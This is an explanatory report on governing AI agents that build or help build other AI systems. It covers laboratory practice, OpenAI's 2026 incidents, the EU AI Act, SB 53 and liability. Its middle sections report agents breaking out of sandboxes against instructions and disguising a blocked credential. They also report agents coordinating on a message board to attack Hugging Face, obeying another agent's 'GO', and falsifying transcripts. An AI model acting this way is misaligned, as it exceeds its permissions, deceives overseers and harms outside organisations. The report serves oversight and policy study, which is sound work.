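To detect later changes, the pipeline needs a record of exactly what the owner approved. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a hash of the agent's definition and comparing it with a hash of the running version at the start of each task. If they differ, the agent can't run until it is registered again. The definition should include the exact model version, because otherwise a provider could update the model without changing the hash.

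The machine time is cheap. Suppose a builder proposes 40 changes a month, and each must pass 300 test claims plus 30 runs for each of four safeguards, for a total of 420 runs per change. At 2 cents a run, roughly what a small model cost in the budget-review task that Yang and colleagues studied, the month's testing costs $336. If only four of the changes need a person to review them, at half an hour each, the owner spends two hours on review instead of the 20 it would take to review all 40. The owner also has to replace the hidden test claims from time to time.

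Payments would also sometimes stop for technical reasons. If a company's policy engine fails, the company has to choose between blocking every action and letting agents run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking wherever regulations require the control. For travel claims, blocking does little harm, because some employees just get their money a day late. A faulty update at the end of the month would create more pressure to skip the gates, because hundreds of claims could be waiting. The company should therefore keep the last approved version ready to run, so that the owner can switch back to it immediately while the repaired version goes through the normal checks.

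## How do AI laboratories govern agents that help build AI?

AI laboratories use agents to write software, some of which trains, tests and monitors the next model. That model may then do the same work on its own successor, so an undetected error could end up in the model that people later rely on to find errors. By comparison, a finance department that distrusts a new version of its expense agent can go back to the previous one. Most of what outsiders know about the laboratories' use of agents in this work comes from the laboratories themselves.

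### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research doubted an earlier version of the 90% claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The narrower 80% figure is easier to believe, though it is still Anthropic's own count.

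The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they could produce four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

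Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged whether each session succeeded, and models often overrate work by models from their own family. This bias could easily inflate the 76%, but it wouldn't explain such a large rise unless the bias also grew.

People still choose most of the research directions. To test whether Claude could help them choose, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of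 the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer a model's suggestion about 42% of the time, so letting the model make every choice would probably make the research worse.

There is less detail about OpenAI. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and the two would call for very different controls.

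Anthropic has the same difficulty with code review as other software companies, and calls human review a new bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is an improvement, but the other two thirds would still have reached users. The estimate also leaves out false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

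### Agents that do safety research

Laboratories also use agents to study how to make other models safe. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The experiment measured the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

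recovered share = (*s* − *s*_weak) / (*s*_strong − *s*_weak).

Here *s*_weak is the weak supervisor's score, *s*_strong is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *s* is the strong model's score with the method under test. If *s*_weak were 60 and *s*_strong were 80, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6, and one that recovered 97% would bring it to 79.4.

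Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had about ten times as many hours, so the result doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour. That difference in hours may not matter much to a laboratory that can run many agents at once.

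People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, perhaps because the agents had fitted their methods to the particular models they could test, just as builder agents fit their work to known test cases. Much safety research also has no score that agents can raise so directly.

A wrong result from an agent's experiment could do more damage than an ordinary bug. As Transformer points out, a capable model could quietly sabotage research by changing some numbers, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards dead ends. An honest mistake could have the same effect. If an agent's experiment is part of the case for releasing a model, a laboratory should at least have someone repeat the experiment with code the agent didn't write.

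### Safety frameworks and internal use

Before the incidents of 2026, some AI companies already had policies with conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of capability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Requiring safeguards at "High" only before deployment makes sense for a model that might help a stranger make a weapon, but a model that is dangerous because it speeds up AI research may do most of its work inside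 the laboratory, before any release.

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The advisory group can therefore recommend a stop but can't order one over leadership's objection.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might get round human oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which this had happened.

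### The model that kept trying

The first case involved a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, but this one often looked for a way out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub. It took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results there.

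In another test, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and carried on. It described this openly to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI's controls had checked one action at a time, and each of these steps could seem acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session rather than single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user knows the task and can answer quickly, but also wants it finished. Under separation of duties, a second person would decide about serious alarms.

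To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but gives no figure, and it rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model could stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

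### The Hugging Face incident

The second case was much larger. On 8 July, OpenAI began a set of automated cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered an improvised message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person telling them to.

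An internal research model did most of this, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Builders in the Meta-Agent Challenge had also broken the rules when they were blocked, but here far more agents faced impossible tasks, and they could share what they learned.

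The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained the answers. The scorer made no such check, so the operation didn't improve their scores.

Training probably contributed. In one training run behind the internal model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch, and some received rewards for solutions they had obtained that way. One agent copied the program it was meant to recreate and received a high reward.

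Some agents refused to join the attack. Another recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but continued when a different agent posted "GO" on the board. The only check was the paused agent's own judgement, and it treated the message as authorisation although the other agent had no authority to give it.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The following sequence combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

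| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
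| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service | The security team opened an incident and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI had not yet linked it to its own agents |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the link |

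Some people knew about the message board, but those who could have stopped the tests didn't find out in time. Rebuilding the service erased the board as a side effect, but the agents had a new one within days. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, so human reaction speed had little to do with the delay.

The tests lacked several safeguards. OpenAI had not applied the system prompts, automatic reviewers and safety classifiers in the harness its customers use. Nor was it running its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In an August post, OpenAI explains that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It apparently didn't consider testing equally risky, even though models in cybersecurity tests are instructed to break into systems.

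OpenAI later estimated that its production harness and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve how the monitor detects this kind of behaviour, so the incident is no longer a fair test. Even a mediocre monitor, though, would probably have caught something in 70,000 messages.

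Monitoring also relies on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, by showing a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but a monitor should still compare the transcript with logs from the machines themselves, which an agent has less chance to alter.

### How quickly can OpenAI stop its agents?

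OpenAI tightened its rules several times in 2026:

| Period in 2026 | Work covered | What stops the work | Intended or reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Internal sessions with the long-running model | The monitor pauses the session, and the user may resume it | No figure |
| August | Training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of tools by the newer Astra models | Safety, security and research teams | An alert within 30 minutes, then a pause within 30 more unless staff can rule out a real problem |
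| September | Reinforcement learning only | An alert calls a person and pauses the run automatically | Before the run causes harm |
| October–November | Every training run and test for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use with tools | A central stop system, once it receives an order | 35 seconds after the order |

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the August rule applies when an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary. A run could still continue for about an hour after the first sign of a problem. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of its creation, so stopping the run within an hour would have helped but would not have prevented all harm.

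OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored models need. This is a large expense for a laboratory, though small compared with having to pause its most important training.

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists their main recommendations. Training should avoid rewarding cheating. The automatic graders should not see a model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to hide its plans. Developers should also store transcripts where nobody can change them afterwards, though this would not help if an agent had falsified an entry while writing it.

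OpenAI presents these guidelines as a step towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long expected such arguments for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September. The guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment.

By 18 November, the rules had expanded. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how often the group will be involved.

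The central stop system is called the Control Room. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the Control Room can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research projects don't have to build their own off switches.

Thirty-five seconds is about 1% of the hour that the August rule allows for noticing and judging a problem, so a faster switch would make almost no difference now. Better monitors, and people with clear authority to act on what they detect, would save much more time.

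On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to detect what its agents were doing after they rebuilt the board. The September breach happened despite the tighter isolation that followed the July incident, so the monitoring had improved more clearly than the containment.

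### The pauses and how they ended

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in the months after the incident. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer and hadn't resumed when OpenAI published its incident report on 26 August.

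The second pause followed the September breach and lasted 11 days, ending on 1 October. It covered training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then fixed these flaws.

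OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out harder routes, and the long-running model had spent an hour looking for a way out. A team of agents can also find a dozen flaws and still miss others. The pause did lead to repairs that might otherwise have waited, and OpenAI later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

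In both cases, OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to restart. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review they had done earlier that year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

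OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began a wider review of the agents' behaviour. That number doesn't show how severe the incidents were, since an incident could be anything from a stray request to a break-in. The organisations couldn't have known to ask, so a laboratory's willingness to search its own records and report what it finds is an important control.

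### What outside evaluators can check

OpenAI, for example, let outsiders investigate the July incident. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back when they raised questions about the data. They received about 1,300 full transcripts and the contents of the main message board.

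Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They needed it because the transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. So the independent check on a large automated system depended partly on another automated system, much of which apparently ran on OpenAI's models.

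OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators were free to say publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it hadn't, except where the report notes otherwise. They also write that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Their candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows the weakness of an arrangement in which the company decides whether to invite the evaluators back.

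Evaluators who work permanently inside a laboratory could avoid some of these problems. They would already know the systems when something went wrong and could look at a test before it ran. In June, they might have questioned the decision to let the evaluation continue. But they would depend on the company for daily access and might come to see its habits as normal. To be of much use, they would need to choose what to examine, publish without the company's approval except for genuine secrets, and confirm repairs before work resumes, a step the October review lacked.

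### Should laboratories slow down?

Anthropic argues that if the world could effectively slow the development of advanced AI, having more time to deal with its consequences would probably be good. Models already misbehave sometimes, and if they build their successors, rare faults could become more frequent and harder to understand, until people lose control. OpenAI takes a similar position. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI also says such self-improvement isn't happening today.

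The main objection is that a laboratory that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. Verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could gain a large advantage. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Anthropic notes that comparable regimes for weapons took decades to build.

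This objection is strong against a long pause meant to give governments and society time to adapt, because one company can't provide that time. It is weaker against a short pause for repairs. OpenAI didn't need a competitor's agreement when it paused alone for 11 days in September, found ways out of its own sandboxes and closed them.

Another objection is that progress may slow even without a pause. Anthropic considers whether more computing might fail to produce better judgement, or whether chips and electricity might run short, but thinks this is unlikely. Even if progress did slow, today's agents would need governing, because the July incident required no more capability than existing models already had.

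Laboratories could also keep people in charge of certain decisions, which would slow automated work without stopping it. Those decisions would limit the overall pace of work, as approvals do in other companies. Competition will push each laboratory to automate more of these decisions, and the slowest ones, such as judging whether an alarm is serious or a repair has worked, will be the most tempting to automate.

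## Who answers in law for an agent that an agent built?

A legal duty is harder for a company to drop than a voluntary safeguard that competition has made too expensive, but the law has to assign the duty to someone. If a coding agent wrote, tested and deployed the expense agent, a regulator can't fine the coding agent and an employee can't sue it. The EU AI Act largely avoids this problem by placing its main duties on the people and organisations that bring a system into use, regardless of what wrote the code.

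### Who counts as the provider

The Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider". *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority or similar body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark.

A builder agent is neither a person nor an organisation, so it can't be a provider. A company can't argue that its expense agent has no provider just because no person wrote it. Either the company developed the agent with a tool, or it had the agent developed. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) says the wording about having a system developed needs careful analysis, but here the company is the provider on either reading.

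A company can be an agent's provider under the Act without selling it. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use. A company that builds its own expense agent is therefore both the agent's provider and its "deployer", the Act's term for whoever uses a system under their authority.

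The answer changes with the arrangement:

| How the company gets the agent | Likely provider |
|---|---|
| An employee's coding agent builds it for internal use | The company |
| A consultant's coding agent builds it to order, and the company runs it under its own name | The company, which had it developed |
| A software firm's coding agent builds it, and the firm sells it under its own brand | The software firm |
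| The company buys an ordinary agent and has a builder turn it into a high-risk one | The company, for the changed agent |

The rows apply the Act's wording to invented cases and are not court rulings. The first row is weakest on the phrase "under its own name or trademark", because an internal tool may have no name except `finance-agent`. A lawyer could argue that a company avoids its duties by leaving the agent unbranded, though that would be a strange result.

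In Google's lab for the expense agent, Google supplies the coding tool but doesn't decide to put the agent into service. The company that makes the underlying model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. An employee could in theory be a provider, since the definition includes individuals, but someone who builds a tool at work would normally be acting for their employer.

Much also depends on the new agent's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A builder agent often writes that documentation. If it adds a line about "assessing employee compliance" only for style, it may still have changed the new agent's legal purpose, and the company will have trouble disowning a document it published.

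The European Commission says the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents, although agents aren't a separate legal category. Its answer on the subject discusses combinations of several agents but not agents that build others, and the Commission calls its thinking preliminary.

### When one sentence makes the agent high-risk

The Act imposes few or no requirements on most AI systems. When preparing the law, the European Commission estimated that 85% of systems would face none. An expense agent that chats with employees would at least have to tell them they are dealing with AI.

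The longer list of duties applies to high-risk systems, including some that employers use to manage workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place a corporate travel planner outside the high-risk class, even though employees who use it must keep to the company's price limits. An agent that pays claims under $50 and passes the rest to a manager seems similar.

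Suppose the finance manager then also asks for the agent to keep a score of how often each employee submits unusual claims and send it to human resources. The guidelines include systems that monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour, and give "employee risk profiling" as an example. The builder could make this change in minutes, and the agent would then very probably be high-risk.

The original request to flag anything "out of the norm" is closer to the boundary than it looks. An agent that compares a hotel bill with a list of normal prices is checking a claim, but if it compares the bill with the employee's own past claims, it is beginning to evaluate the employee. The guidelines exclude systems that an employer uses purely to protect company assets, so a fraud check may be excluded, provided nobody uses its results in appraisals. They also exclude some tools that warn only the worker about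 a mistake, but the expense agent's warnings go to a manager. A builder that chooses between these designs is making a choice with legal consequences, possibly without telling anyone.

Three ways of trying to avoid the Act's high-risk rules don't work well. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that a system that profiles people can't use this exemption. Adding a manager's signature doesn't help either, because according to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Splitting the work among several agents also doesn't help, because the guidelines treat linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

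The builder usually finishes before the built agent starts work, so it probably isn't part of that single system. A builder that rewrites the scoring rules every night is harder to separate from the agent that applies them. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Before the system goes into service, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. For employment systems, the provider does this assessment itself. A company could easily let the agent that built the system write the assessment too, which would bring back the problems of a builder testing its own product.

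The provider also needs a quality management system, which must include an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. For the expense agent, an entry such as "the finance team" wouldn't show who approves a change to the scoring rules. The European Commission says the Act doesn't otherwise prescribe how a company should govern itself.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those that manage workers, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission.

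### An agent that changes every day

A conformity assessment describes a system at one moment. If the company later makes a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The rule applies even if the same company goes on using the system internally, according to *Article 43.4*, myctrl.tools' copy of that part of the Act.

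*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists kinds of change that could affect compliance, including new tools, new agent scaffolding and revised system prompts that unlock new abilities. An automatic search that rewrites the harness could therefore make a substantial modification without touching the model. A vendor could also make one by replacing the model, even if the company leaves its own code alone. Schnurr doesn't think every such change is substantial, and he wants regulators to publish examples of changes that are and changes that aren't.

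Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a system that keeps learning in use doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. The recital describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A search that adjusts the wording of a prompt could fit this description, although it changes the harness rather than the model. It would be much harder to argue that giving the agent access to personnel files only changes how it carries out the same function.

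The provider therefore has a reason to write a broad plan for future changes. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice, because the breadth of the first assessment determines who has to do later ones. A plan that allowed "any improvement to accuracy" would be convenient, but an assessor could learn little from it about what the agent might become.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the plan allows any update that raises the error rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points. If the pipeline compares each version with the previous day's, 250 daily updates could all pass and together add 25 points. The pipeline should compare every version with the one the provider assessed. It also needs to check that the agent's intended purpose hasn't changed, since an agent could become more accurate while starting to score employees.

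A full reassessment, when necessary, may be less work than it sounds. Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. With an agent, however, it is difficult to know which aspects those are, because deleting one sentence from the instructions can affect every claim.

A change to one system can also affect another. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate patients' risks before surgery, and another vendor's system uses the estimate to decide when to alert staff afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system within its approved plan. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may give worse alerts although nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should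 reassess the combination.

The Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly. The European Commission's draft, written before the Omnibus took effect, gives that date as 2 August 2026. An older agent that rewrites itself could lose this exemption quickly, and the company might not know exactly when.

Schnurr finds the Act least suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Suppose the expense agent has access to the personnel database and, without being asked, begins to rank employees to decide whose receipts to read first. The rule on changing a system's purpose is written for changes that somebody chose. A regulator could treat the ranking either as a new purpose or as a fault in a system still meant to check expenses. The company would have to fix it either way, but its other duties could differ a lot.

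### What the suppliers owe

A company that changes a bought agent in a way that makes it high-risk takes over as provider, but it may know little about how the original works. The European Commission's *Article 25* therefore requires the first provider to help. Since the Omnibus, this help has specifically included adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

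A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so vendors of general-purpose agents have an obvious reason to do so. When assessing whether a vendor's own system is high-risk, the European Commission doesn't accept an exclusion in the terms of service if the vendor's advertising promotes high-risk uses. The same standard would make sense for this duty, but Article 25 doesn't state it.

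Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of models, tools and services that are "used or integrated in" the system. This clearly covers the model inside the expense agent, but it may not cover a builder agent that wrote the code and then stopped. The article's next paragraph, on voluntary contract terms, refers more broadly to tools "used for or integrated into" such systems, which describes a builder much better. Until a court or regulator settles whether the requirement covers builder agents, the company should ask the builder's vendor for an agreement, because it may need the vendor's logs to explain a fault.

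Free and open-source tools are exempt from the requirement, but general-purpose models are not. Google's open-source Agent Development Kit would probably be exempt. A company using the kit would have the source code, but nobody would have a duty under this paragraph to explain it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle some of these points.

### Agents that help build AI inside a laboratory

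The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A model used only to develop its successor may therefore stay outside the Act for months, depending partly on where it runs and whether the work still counts as development.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) directly addresses developers' internal use of their own models. Under the version signed in September 2025, most duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026, these developers have had to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers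 must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these internal risks every three months or on another agreed schedule.

SB 53 neither forbids a model to build its successor nor requires a person to approve each step. The developer chooses most of its own safeguards, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow its own published framework. For a company with billions in revenue, the embarrassment of a violation may matter more than the fine.

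The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even without an injury, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, but it is debatable whether such small-scale falsification would meet that test. An incident could therefore be serious enough to stop a laboratory's work and still not clearly require a report.

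### Who pays for the damage

Compliance with the AI Act doesn't settle who compensates a person the agent has harmed. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists questions that existing law leaves open, including whether an agent's promise binds the user who instructed it, how courts should divide liability for harm among users, developers and intermediaries, and whether any of them could be guilty of a crime.

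Agency law determines when one party answers for another that acts on its behalf, but it traditionally deals with agents who are legal persons, owe duties and can be sued, none of which is true of software. A court can instead treat the expense agent as the company's tool, which leads to much the same result for the injured person without giving the software any legal status.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. The claim was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply just as well to a chatbot that another program had written.

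The harder disputes come after the injured party has been paid. Suppose the expense agent wrongly reports an employee for fraud, the company dismisses her, and she wins a claim against it. The company may then try to recover the money from the tool vendor or the model maker. The vendor can reply that the company wrote a vague prompt and approved the result. The model maker can point out that it never saw this harness, and that the same model behaves differently in different harnesses.

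Each reply could be right. To decide between them, a court would need to know what the employee asked for, what the builder added, which tests it ran and what the company checked. Provenance records would supply much of this evidence. Those records might also count against a company that let the builder test its own work, because published research has shown how unreliable such tests can be.

Courts often judge care by comparing it with what others in the same business do, but there is little public information about how agent developers handle safety. Kolt's team documented 67 agents in its AI Agent Index. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. The index appeared before most of today's agent-building products, so current practice may be better.

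The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier to bring over products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but claims for purely financial losses, such as an unpaid hotel bill, would still depend on contracts and national law.

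### Should one named person answer for the agent?

If liability falls on a company as a whole, it may give no one inside a strong reason to look at the agent. A commentary in the National Law Review proposes a rule modelled on financial regulation. Broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their clients, must supervise their automated systems as well as their staff and name the people responsible for that supervision. If a trading algorithm malfunctions, the firm can't escape liability by blaming the software.

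A company with a highly autonomous agent would similarly appoint a senior person to answer for what it does. That person would need to understand the agent and have the authority to pause or restrict it. Written procedures would set out who monitors the agent and when a problem goes to a human reviewer. Supervision would increase with autonomy, so an agent that drafts emails would need little. A model would need documented human approval before it modified itself or built its successor.

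The proposal has a practical advantage over rules about particular technologies because regulators wouldn't have to understand every harness or update the rules whenever builders changed. They could ask who was responsible, what that person knew and why they didn't stop the agent. The proposal would also cover a builder that produces ordinary business tools, which can be risky even if their purpose isn't on an official list.

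Existing official guidance recommends similar measures but is voluntary. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as the National Law Review describes it, organisations should define roles for overseeing AI and be able to shut systems down. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its standard security controls to single agents and multi-agent systems. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and to set checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. All of this could apply to a builder, but a company would have to decide for itself whether creating a new agent requires such approval.

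The main objection is that a supervisor without the time or power to supervise merely takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the rest. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", although the company was at least partly responsible for the missing controls, which shows how easily a supervisor could be blamed in this way.

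The workload strengthens the objection. If one person supervises 25 agents that each change 40 times a month, spending half an hour on every change would take 500 hours a month, more than three full-time jobs. Automatic checks that safely removed nine tenths of the reviews would reduce this to 50 hours, so a supervisor's title on an organisation chart doesn't show whether one person can do the job.

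Financial supervisors can also question a trader and expect the trader to fear dismissal, but neither works reliably with an agent. The comparison with finance is a good argument for assigning responsibility, but weaker evidence that supervising agents will work.

The AI Act partly addresses the objection. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor with 500 hours of reviews a month and no power to stop a release plainly lacks that support. This duty will start with the other high-risk rules. Until then, a company that wants the protection of a named supervisor has to provide the time and authority on its own initiative.

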